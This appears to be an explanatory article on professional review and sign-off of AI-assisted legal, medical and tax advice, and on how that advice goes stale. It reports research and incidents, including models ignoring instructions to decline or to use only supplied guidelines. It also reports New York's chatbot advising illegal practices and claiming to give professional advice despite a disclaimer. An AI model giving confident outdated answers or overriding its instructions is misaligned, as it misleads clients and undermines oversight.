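# Human review and sign-off of AI-assisted professional advice, and keeping automated advice up to date

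## What AI-assisted advice is and who answers for it

Lawyers, accountants, surveyors, clinicians and financial advisers sell advice that their clients usually cannot check. Many of them now use AI systems to research or draft part of it, and some firms let a chatbot answer clients directly. Professional advice is AI-assisted if an AI system produced a part that matters to the conclusion, whether or not a person edited it. To keep the advice reliable, a named person reviews and approves it before it goes out, and somebody maintains the system so that its answers stay correct when laws, professional standards or a client's circumstances change.

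Suppose a landlord in Germany gives a tenant notice in February 2025. The tenant objects by email, pleading hardship, and the landlord asks a lawyer whether an email counts. The lawyer asks an AI system, which drafts a clear half-page saying that an objection needs a handwritten signature, so the email has no effect. She reads the draft, corrects the spelling of a name and sends it as her own advice. The advice is wrong because the law changed on 1 January 2025. Section 574b of the German Civil Code previously required a signed letter, but it now accepts a legible declaration on a durable medium if it names the sender, and an email meets that test. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) used this legal question to test how language models handle amended statutes.

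Lawyers and accountants now routinely work this way. In the survey for Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), 74% of professionals said they use AI tools several times a week. The survey covered 1,816 people in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade in March and April 2026. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to these professions, and the sample leaves out clinicians and surveyors, so the figure is a rough guide. Research is the most common use in law and tax. Among people who use generative AI (systems that write new text on request), 80% of those in law use it for legal research and 69% of those in tax and accounting use it for tax research, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026). So the AI system often supplies the rule behind the advice as well as its wording.

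### Three arrangements

Like the landlord's lawyer, many doctors who answer patients' messages stand between an AI system and the person it helps advise. The patient writes through an online portal, a model drafts a reply, and the physician edits and sends it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes one live study, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, of 10,679 replies. Physicians with access to the drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In the study's examples, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but rewrote the substance.

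In another arrangement, a chatbot answers the client and staff later check a random selection of its outputs, called a dip sample. The client already has the answer by then, so a check can correct an error but not prevent it. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, writing for the surveyors' professional body RICS, explain that its AI standard accepts random checks where a system produces a high volume of outputs. The firm stays accountable for every output, including those nobody checked.

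A chatbot can also answer without anyone checking. Some firms stop checking gradually. The founder of Botkeeper, a bookkeeping software company, told Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* that his staff at first reviewed every recommendation the software made, then only those with less than 99% confidence, and eventually none. Botkeeper's software sorts transactions and doesn't give advice, but an advisory service could phase out review in the same way.

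Utah is planning such a transition for prescription renewals. The company Doctronic runs a chatbot there that renews existing prescriptions, under an agreement in which the state relaxes some of its rules. In phase one, a licensed practitioner authorises every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company will check 10% of cases in phase two and a random sample in phase three, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a different handover, in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

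The early results suggest what changes when a firm goes from checking every renewal to checking a sample. Over five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended and wanted more information on the rest. At that rate, checking all of 1,000 recommended renewals would raise 90 queries before any medicine went out, while a 10% sample taken afterwards would find about nine of them. Many of the queries may have been unnecessary, since a second physician usually thought the renewal sound. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the renewals, so counting only those that neither approved, a full check would find 30 and the sample about three. The results rest on the judgment of Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

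### How the systems produce an answer

An advisory chatbot is a conversational system that answers questions from clients or staff on professional matters. It may use fixed rules, a language model or both, and the person checking it needs to know which, because rules and language models fail in different ways.

A rule-based adviser follows instructions that people wrote in advance. It would ask the landlord whether the objection came as a signed letter and, if the answer was no, display a prepared text stating that the objection is invalid. The same facts produce the same answer until somebody rewrites the rule.

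A language model generates answers from numbers called parameters, rather than from such a list of rules. Its developers set these parameters by training the model on a very large body of text. The model writes an answer fragment by fragment, each one a likely continuation of the text so far. Likely text can be false, and a model can produce a convincing citation of a case that does not exist. Sawhney and colleagues point to a public database that by early 2026 listed more than 1,300 court matters worldwide involving such AI-generated material.

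A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. Prior and colleagues used 1 November 2024 as the cutoff. A model trained only on earlier text has learned the version of Section 574b that required a signed letter. It will tend to apply that rule to the landlord's email, and may show no doubt. Without access to outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 attempted all 115 of their questions about later amendments, although its instructions allowed it to decline when it lacked the information.

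Retrieval means searching a store of documents, such as statutes or guidance, when a question is asked and giving the relevant passages to the model along with the question. The model uses both to compose its answer. The firm can update such a system by replacing the text in the store, without changing the model. A correct answer then depends on whether the store holds the right version of the law and whether the search finds it.

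### Review, sign-off and supervision

Accountants tend to use "human in the loop" for all the human work around these systems, but the people Accounting Today interviewed meant quite different things by it. A managing director at KPMG counts everyone in the firm as a human in the loop, while Botkeeper's founder means a person who takes part in the software's individual decisions. OJ Laos, who directs the AI lab at the accounting firm Armanino, compared the phrase to calling something "all natural". Because its meaning varies so much, people who run the controls need narrower terms.

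Review means checking a piece of advice against its sources and the client's facts. Sign-off is a named person's recorded decision to issue the advice and answer for it. Supervision means continually directing the people and systems that produce advice by deciding which tools staff may use and for what, training staff, and making sure the checks happen.

A firm can have any of these without the others. Suppose a surveying practice uses AI to summarise leases, and a tenant wants to know when she can leave. Sawhney and colleagues warn that such a summary can miss how an unusual break clause (a term that lets a party end the lease early) affects the client. A trainee checks the summary against the lease, spots the missing clause and corrects the text, and the office emails it with no surveyor's name attached. The trainee has reviewed the summary properly, but nobody has signed it off. In the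 same office, a partner approves thirty summaries in ten minutes by pressing a button beside each. All thirty carry a name and a date, but nobody has compared any of them with its lease. David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, says that people given a routine task "click and click and click and click and don't think".

Meanwhile, the practice may have an AI policy, an approved list of systems and a committee that checks usage daily, as KPMG's does through a dashboard. This supervision can run smoothly while the people at both desks work as before. It also covers only the tools the firm knows about, and 34% of the professionals in the Thomson Reuters survey admitted to using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned.

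The accounting firm RSM describes a procedure that combines review and approval. The person who used the AI checks its output first, followed by a senior on the project and then a manager, director or partner. Tax specialists also read any tax position paper the AI helped draft. This is the firm's own account of its policy, and it includes no error rates.

The definition of review should include checking the advice against the client's facts, because the AI system may never have had them. In the clinic described in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, the model that drafted replies to patients had access to their medications but not to the doctors' notes. A draft written without those notes can follow every guideline and still be wrong for the patient.

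### Why a licensed person answers for the advice

Professions settled who answers for advice long before AI. Haupt's *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, in the McGill Law Journal, explains their reasons. Clients consult a professional because they lack her knowledge, which also makes it hard for them to tell good advice from bad. The law therefore regulates the adviser. She needs a licence, which is meant to establish her competence before she advises anyone. She owes the client fiduciary duties, which require her to act with care and in the client's interest. A disciplinary body can punish her if she falls below the profession's standard, and a client harmed by bad advice can sue her for malpractice. Some regulators also make firms carry insurance so that there is money to pay claims.

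Haupt argues that regulators should start from this framework when AI enters the relationship. Clients have the same interest in accurate and complete advice however it is produced, and the obligations should fall on the professional who uses the AI, since software cannot bear them. She also sees limits to the framework. The threat of losing a licence can deter a professional but not a machine-learning system. A licensed lawyer or doctor may also understand too little of the technology to supervise it. Professional rules require independent judgement, and some commentators think that a lawyer who relies blindly on an AI system's results may already be in breach. Where a system gives advice without a professional supervising it, Haupt proposes licensing the system itself in advance.

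The solicitors' regulator in England and Wales, the SRA, applied its existing framework when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to take businesses through small claims for unpaid debts. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry a minimum level of insurance. Clients must approve each step, but their approval is consent and cannot replace review, because they come to the firm for legal knowledge they lack. The founder told Legal Futures (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*) that he was initially checking all the documents from live claims himself and planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in them.

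Responsibility in the Utah pilot is harder to trace. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But Michelle Mello, who teaches law and health policy at Stanford, thinks the contract is unclear about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that the state has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. A licensing board can hold physicians accountable while they authorise each renewal, but it is much less clear whom it could hold accountable once they stop.

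Professionals differ on who has final responsibility for an error in AI-assisted work. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 47% said the individual professional does.

### Wrong on the day, or wrong later

Suppose the lawyer had instead sent her letter about signed objections in June 2024, when it was correct. The landlord files it, and when a tenant objects by email the following February, he rereads it and ignores the objection. The letter has become stale advice, which is advice that was right under an earlier version of the law, or on earlier facts, but is wrong now. A prescription renewal that was right in March, for example, can be dangerous in May if the patient has since started a second medicine.

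The February letter was wrong when the lawyer sent it. She would have seen the error if she had opened the current statute, just as a surveyor who opens the lease sees the missing break clause. Approval before issue can stop such mistakes. The June letter, however, would rightly have passed even the strictest review. To protect that client, somebody had to notice in January that Section 574b had changed, find the letters that relied on the old version and write to the people who had them. This work is maintenance, and even careful approval before issue can't replace it.

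A chatbot that nobody maintains exposes clients to both risks. If nobody updates its rules or its store of statutes after 1 January 2025, every new answer about emailed objections is wrong when the client gets it, and clients who asked in 2024 still have the old answer. A lawyer who issues the drafts herself can catch the new errors one at a time, provided she knows that the rule has changed. Staff who check a sample of answers will find some of the errors, but only after clients have read them. If nobody checks, the firm may not learn of the problem until a landlord loses his case and tells them.

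## How automated advice goes out of date

On 26 September 2024 the German Bundestag passed the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), an act to reduce bureaucracy that changed the rule on tenants' objections. From 1 January 2025 tenants could object in text form, such as an email, instead of by signed letter, as the legal publisher Haufe explains. An emailed objection was therefore invalid on 20 December 2024 but valid a month later.

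A firm whose chatbot advises landlords had about three months to prepare. It needed to find every part of the system that contained the old rule: the model's parameters, the documents the system retrieves, the rules and instructions staff had written, the facts stored about each client, and the answer key used to test the system. Updating one of these does not update the others.

Even someone looking for the difference can miss it. In some other provisions, the act only replaced the word "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform", as Germany's official law gazette shows (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024). In everyday speech an email is "in writing" too, so someone skimming both versions could easily think they mean the same. The act also dropped the signature requirement for long-term commercial leases, according to a paper from the tenants' association Deutscher Mieterbund (2025), so a surveyors'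 chatbot that advised on such leases would have gone out of date on the same day.

### What the model learned in training

Training fixes a model's parameters, so what it learned can become wrong when the law is later amended. A model can also learn the old rule if the amendment comes shortly before the cutoff. The gazette published the act on 29 October 2024, three days before the cutoff that Prior and colleagues used. Almost everything written about Section 574b by then would have described the old signed-letter rule. Nothing in the model marks that rule as expired, and it writes the old answer as fluently as when it was correct.

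To measure this problem, Prior and colleagues built a set of 312 questions on German statutes, including the civil, commercial, tax and building codes. A language model compared successive versions of a provision and wrote a short case whose answer depended on which version applied. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked all 697 drafts and rejected more than half, for reasons such as a purely editorial amendment or a legal error in the model answer. Of the questions they kept, 115 concern amendments after the cutoff, including the one about the emailed objection. The other 197 concern events governed by an older version of the law.

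ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the 115 questions first from their training alone and then with web search. They also answered them with retrieval from a store of statutes that recorded when each version was in force. A program took the date of the events from the question. This as-of date determines which version of the law governs. The program excluded every version not in force on that date, and the system searched the rest. The researchers tried two search methods. One compared the meaning of the question with the statutory text, and the other had the model choose paragraphs from the statute's table of contents. The two performed about equally well.

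Another language model graded the answers. A legal expert independently graded 192 answers from across the study, and the expert's grades closely matched the model's. The table shows the share of the 115 answers that earned a perfect grade on each measure.

| Model and sources | Right outcome | Correct reasoning | Right version of the law | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, no sources | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
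| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, dated statutes, search by meaning | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no sources | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated statutes, search by meaning | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |

Without sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 46 of the 115 questions. Some of these may reflect guessing rather than partial knowledge, because many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as whether the tenant's email was valid, and a coin toss would get half of those right. The researchers also chose amendments that change the answer, so a model that always applied the old rule would get nearly all the yes-or-no questions wrong. None of ChatGPT-5.1's answers earned a perfect grade for reasoning. It might, for example, accept the tenant's email because of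 an imagined exception to the signature rule. The landlord would then have the right conclusion, but the same reasoning could give the next client a wrong answer about a similar message.

Unlike ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes followed the instruction to decline. It declined 22 questions but answered the other 93, and it reached the right outcome on only 28. A firm therefore can't rely on such an instruction to stop outdated answers.

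Web search helped Claude much more than ChatGPT. Each model generates its own search queries, if it searches at all, and pages describing the old law can stay online for years. The dated store did far better, but ChatGPT-5.1's reasoning was often flawed or incomplete even when its conclusion was right. With search by meaning, it reached the right outcome on 96 questions and reasoned fully correctly on only 57, a gap of at least 39. The questions also stated the date of the events, which clients often leave out.

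Newer models may well have learned the 2025 version of Section 574b, but they will have the same difficulty with laws that changed after their own training cutoffs.

### Telling a stale answer from an invented one

A model can also be wrong because it has made something up. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) call this confabulation in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, and distinguish it from stale recall, in which the model gives an answer that used to be correct. When they asked Llama-2, an older model, who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, which is stale recall. Naming someone who had never coached the club would have been confabulation.

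An outdated rule is harder to catch in review than an invented court case. If the model has invented a case, a search for it should find nothing. But Section 574b is a real provision, and a reviewer who looks it up in a commentary from 2023 will find the signed-letter rule there. That confirms the provision exists, but not that the rule is current.

A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its answer is stale. One measure of confidence is entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next fragments of text. Low entropy means that it strongly favours one continuation. In the six models that Elbadry and colleagues tested, average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale answers and 2.93 for invented ones, but the ranges overlapped a great deal. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the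 stale answers, and the models were more confident in 31% of the stale answers than in a typical correct one.

The researchers had more success with the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from these numbers whether a fact had changed since the model was trained. They scored it by how often it rated a changed fact as more likely to have changed than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 83% to 95%, depending on the model, while the methods based on confidence or general truthfulness averaged 49% to 57%. A separate probe scored 89% to 99% at distinguishing outdated answers from invented ones.

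This is promising, but advisory firms can't yet do much with it. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters, and none had a cutoff later than June 2024. The questions were about heads of government, football coaches, company chairs and owners, not law or medicine. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, which firms usually don't have when they rent a model through a vendor's interface.

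### When the old law still applies

Telling the system to always use the newest law causes the opposite error, because courts usually judge events by the law in force when they happened. In another question from Prior and colleagues, an auditor negligently approves a company's accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the current cap for such a company is €1.5 million. A system that applied the current cap would treat the full loss as recoverable and overstate the company's claim by €200,000.

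In tests of newer models without sources, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome on 50% of the 113 historical questions that depended on a single provision, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 35%. When given dated statutes, they reached 73% and about 80%. With web search, ChatGPT-5.2 scored 47%. Web search worked noticeably better for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, probably because search engines favour current text.

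*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in real disputes. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts kept applying the old ones to many earlier events. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. They gave each model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. The score is the number of provisions the model named correctly, in the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court named. If the court cited three articles and the model named those three plus an irrelevant one, the model would score 0.75.

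All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored at least 0.70 where the Code applied, but none scored above 0.24 where the old law applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.01 under the old law. In most of the errors, the models cited the Code instead of an older statute.

The researchers tested separately whether the models lacked knowledge of the old law. They showed each model the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an earlier statute. The models scored between 88% and 100% on 50 of these questions. The models also answered more than 80% of 16 questions about when the Code applies to earlier events correctly. So they could usually recognise the old law and state the rule for choosing between versions, but they seldom applied that rule to the facts of a case.

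Scores on old-law cases rose when a short hint reminded the models to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively, but the hint gave no rule for choosing a version. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.24 to 0.42 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.14 to 0.47. Since the hint added no legal knowledge, the gain suggests that the models had defaulted to the newer law without checking the dates. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only to 0.11, so a reminder isn't a dependable remedy.

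Another reason to be careful with the hints is that Huang and colleagues tried them only on old-law cases. A hint that simply made a model favour older law would raise its score on those cases and lower it on new-law ones. GPT-5.6 Sol showed such a trade-off in their tests without hints. It scored 0.12 on old-law cases and 0.79 on new-law cases with its reasoning switched off, and 0.41 and 0.68 respectively at a medium reasoning setting. A firm that adds a reminder about dates should test it on both kinds of case.

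Claude Opus 5.5 still scored only 0.28 to 0.32 on old-law cases, depending on its reasoning setting, against 0.67 to 0.72 on new-law cases. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.33 on old-law cases at its highest reasoning setting and 0.41 at its low one. The study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra.

These results also show a limit of filtering statutes by date. Someone has to decide which date counts. For example, a court may decide a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016. If the system filters for law in force in 2023, it will exclude the law that applies to the guarantee.

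### Documents that the system retrieves

If a statute or guideline changes and nobody replaces the file in the store, the system will keep finding the old text and answering from it. It will also cite the old text, making the answer look well supported.

An early study shows how much the right document can help. The World Health Organization published a new hepatitis B guideline on 29 March 2024. Within a week, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues questioned GPT-4 about five invented patients for whom the advice had changed, as they report in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (2025). One was a man with a raised liver enzyme and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The new guideline lowered the treatment threshold from the 20,000 units set in 2015 to 2,000, so he now qualified for treatment.

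Seven physicians rated whether GPT-4's recommendations for five patients agreed with the new guideline. They found agreement in 18 of 35 ratings (51%) when GPT-4 had only the question, and in 32 (91%) when the researchers attached the guideline. The study is small, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The researchers also chose the correct document themselves, whereas a retrieval system has to find it.

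Current guidance is harder to find when old and new versions sit in the same store. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) put 130 questions on neurology guidelines to models available in 2024. Giving GPT-4o access to a store containing those guidelines raised its share of correct answers from 60% to 87%. But some answers contained outdated material. One drew on a 2010 protocol for diagnosing brain death that the model had learned in training. In other cases, the system retrieved older sources and combined them with current guidance. Adding a new document is therefore not enough to keep advice current if the old one stays in the store without a date.

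Even the latest edition of a guideline can be out of date. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, ran ten chatbots for patients with rheumatic diseases in Germany between September 2025 and January 2026. Each combined GPT-4o with the latest valid German guideline for one disease. One chatbot told a user that none of the drugs called JAK inhibitors was specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of spinal arthritis. Regulators had approved some for the disease, but the guideline didn't yet include the approvals. In feedback, a user named two approved drugs, Rinvoq and Xeljanz.

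The chatbot had followed its source correctly, so someone who compared the answer with the guideline would have passed it. To catch the error, the firm would have needed to track drug approvals as well as new editions of the guideline. User ratings would not have reliably revealed the problem, since patients often can't tell whether medical advice is current. Users approved of 93% of the answers they rated, and their most common complaint was that an answer lacked detail.

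It is unclear how often the chatbots gave outdated answers. A language model rated 79% of all 6,291 answers fully correct, 15% partly correct and 6% incorrect, but the partly correct category combined outdated statements with other minor inaccuracies. The model's correctness ratings agreed well with those of two rheumatologists on a sample of 100 answers (0.82 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model also rated 45% of answers as fully following the guideline, but this figure is much less reliable than those for correctness because its ratings on this question agreed only weakly with a rheumatologist's (0.38).

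Wilhelmi and colleagues also found that the chatbots sometimes answered from the model's training, although they had been told to use only the guideline. These answers were clinically appropriate in the cases they describe, but a firm could replace every document in its store after a rule is amended and still get the old rule from the model.

### Rules and instructions that people wrote

A rule-based adviser applies the law as its authors understood it when they wrote the rules. After 1 January 2025, the landlord's chatbot still rejects every objection that isn't a signed letter, although the law no longer supports this. The software reports no error because it checks only whether it can carry out the instruction, not whether the instruction is still legally correct.

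The old requirement may appear in more than one place. The chatbot might have one rule for deciding whether the email is valid, another for deadline reminders, and a template for the letter to the tenant. If someone corrects only the first, the chatbot could tell the landlord that the email is valid and then produce a letter rejecting it for lack of a signature. Someone might notice that contradiction. If all three stay unchanged, the advice is wrong but consistent, so the error is harder to notice.

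Systems built on language models also contain written rules, usually in the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. In 2023, a firm might have noticed that its model accepted emailed objections too readily and sensibly added a line saying that they need a signature. In 2025, that line conflicts with the current statute in the document store, and the model may follow the line instead of the statute. The people who update the legal documents may not know that the line exists, particularly if a software developer wrote it.

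Thresholds cause the same problem. A clinic's program might use 20,000 as the threshold for recommending hepatitis B treatment, but since the 2024 guideline it should use 2,000 for patients with a raised liver enzyme. The program can't detect the mistake because both are valid numbers. A note beside the number giving its source and date would at least let a person check it.

### Facts about the client

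Advice can also become wrong while the law stays the same, if the facts about a person change. Suppose a clinic's system holds a patient's viral DNA level as 1,500 units, below the 2024 threshold. Six months later, a test at another hospital shows 3,000 and a raised liver enzyme. If these results never reach the clinic's system, the chatbot will apply the guideline to the old number and wrongly advise against treatment, even though the guideline, the model and the program are all up to date.

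Advice can also go out of date because the company changes. In the auditor's case, the lower cap applied because the old law set a higher one only for listed stock corporations, and the company was not one. A system that recorded "not listed" when the client signed up could keep using that answer after the company had changed its legal form and sold shares to the public. An outdated answer may be harder to notice than a blank field because it looks complete.

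A change in the law can make a stored fact inadequate without making it false. Before 2025, the landlord's chatbot needed to record only whether the tenant had sent a signed letter, so it may have stored the answer "no". The new rule also accepts an email that names the tenant, but not a telephone call. The stored "no" could mean that she emailed or that she only telephoned. Correcting the rule won't fix old records like this one; somebody also has to ask what the tenant did.

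### The answers used for testing

Firms can look for such faults with a regression test, a fixed set of questions with known correct answers that they rerun after every change to the system. The answer key can go out of date too. A key written in 2024 would list an emailed objection as invalid. That answer became wrong in January 2025, but the test would still pass a chatbot that gave it and fail one that answered correctly.

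Suppose a firm tests its system on 200 questions, and a new act changes the correct answers to six of them. The old system still scores 200 because the answer key reflects the old law. When the firm updates the system's statutes, the system answers all six questions correctly under the new law, but its score falls to 194. If the firm rejects any update that lowers the score, it will reject this one and keep giving clients the old advice, and the old system's perfect score will make that decision look safe.

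Researchers' tests have similar weaknesses. Prior and colleagues point to LEXam, a set of 4,886 law-exam questions from 2016 to 2023, whose creators noted that some of the answers may have become outdated. GerLayQA pairs about 21,000 questions from the German public with lawyers' answers. Its creators removed questions that relied on statutes that had since been amended, which kept the answers correct but left out the questions that would show whether a model applies old law. A firm's own test will have the same gap if the firm deletes outdated questions without writing new ones on the same provisions.

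A language model that grades answers may have its own training cutoff. Without a current reference answer, it may accept an outdated statement because it learned the same rule as the system it is grading.

A good test result can also stop applying when the provider replaces the model that was tested. Huang and colleagues note that on 24 April 2026 the AI company DeepSeek redirected the names customers had used to access its V3.2 model to a newer model, V4-Flash. A firm whose software used those names would have started getting answers from a different model without changing its own code. The firm would have tested only the old model, and the new one might make different mistakes about which version of the law applies.

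## Advice systems that went on giving wrong answers in use

An advice system can give wrong answers because the law or policy behind them changed, because someone changed part of the system, or because the answers were never right. Someone who tracks new laws will catch outdated answers, but not a broken link between two databases or a mistake present at launch. In the four cases below, the errors were discovered through journalists, a customer and a lucky demonstration, not through the operators' routine checks.

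### A drug code that changed in another system

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert that failed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year, because this heart drug can damage the thyroid. It recognised the drug by an internal ID number. When the number changed in another system, nobody updated the alert, so it stopped appearing for patients newly started on the drug.

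The fault lasted from 2009 until February 2013, according to ThinkReliability, a firm that analyses the causes of failures. Wright found it by chance while demonstrating the system, according to Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter, *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, and the hospital fixed it that month. The newsletter describes the hospital's decision support as probably the most robust of any healthcare organisation's.

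The one-year condition helped hide the fault, because for the first year after the change no patient was missing an alert. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients who have taken the drug for more than a year, and each year 40 of them stop taking it while 40 others pass the one-year mark. The alert still works for all 200 a year after the change, and for about 160 after two years. Doctors still see it regularly, so they have little reason to suspect a problem.

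A changed component caused the fault. The medical advice was still correct, so someone who compared the alert's wording with current guidance would have approved it. To find the fault, the hospital needed to create a test patient whose record listed the drug under its new code, with a start date more than a year earlier, and check whether the alert appeared.

Such faults are common. Wright and colleagues found three more at the same hospital, including a reminder to screen children for lead that stopped working after somebody accidentally edited its rule. In their preliminary survey of chief medical information officers, 93% said their organisations had experienced malfunctions of this kind, and 65% reported at least one a year on average. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from several organisations,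 in which some alerts appeared when they shouldn't have and others failed to appear when they should have.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Six months later, journalists tested it for The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). It told them that restaurants could refuse cash and that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, both of which are illegal in the city.

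At least one answer was out of date. Allen (2024), in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, reported for Reuters that in early April 2024 the chatbot still gave the city's minimum wage as $15 an hour. That was correct at launch, but the wage had risen to $16 at the start of 2024. A shop paying the wage the chatbot gave to five employees, each working 40 hours a week, would have underpaid them by a total of $2,600 over the first 13 weeks of the year.

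Other answers were wrong from the start. MyCity's chatbot said that stores could refuse cash, but a city rule requiring them to accept it had taken effect in November 2020, almost three years before the launch. The chatbot also said that landlords could turn away tenants on rental assistance, which Quartz points out has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. Neither Microsoft nor the city explained the errors. The model may have learned the answer about cash from text written before 2020.

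Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a notice telling users not to treat the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice. But when journalists asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Entrepreneur tried it that Friday and found that it now answered some of the publicised questions correctly, but it still gave the old minimum wage and said that stores could refuse cash.

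The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes weekly reports on the performance of the city's chatbot and continuing updates to its data. Even so, when the auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information. They asked again in the same words and got a detailed answer. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could also change the response. The auditors thought the data updates might be causing some of the inconsistency.

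The city's technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, but the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. Using questions asked, the auditors calculated that accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "Room for Improvement".

The auditors and the technology office also disagreed about user ratings. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors divided 50 by 70 and reported that 71% of the feedback was negative. The technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, roughly 50 divided by 2,200, which counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure may overstate dissatisfaction among all users, since annoyed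 people are probably more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a user can be happy with a wrong answer.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). That was 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice.

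### Air Canada's refund policy

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which stated that the policy didn't cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction on 17 November and didn't get it.

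British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In February 2023, Moffatt had sent the airline a screenshot of the answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The wrong answer had therefore probably been in place for at least three months. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

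Nobody has established why Air Canada's chatbot gave the wrong answer. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Davis (2025), in *Your chatbot, your responsibility?*, treats the case as an example of how language models get things wrong, but Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee could have written the answer incorrectly, or written it correctly under an earlier policy that the airline later changed. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to would have exposed the error in any of these situations.

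### The tax chatbots

In early 2024, the tax-preparation companies TurboTax and H&R Block offered AI chatbots. Steinhardt (2024), in *Tech Columnist*, reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, found them unhelpful or wrong as much as half of the time. One of his questions was about a student from California who goes to college in Arizona. H&R Block's chatbot wrongly answered that she must file tax returns in both states. She needs to file in Arizona only if she earns income there. TurboTax's chatbot responded with general material on renters' credits and filing extensions.

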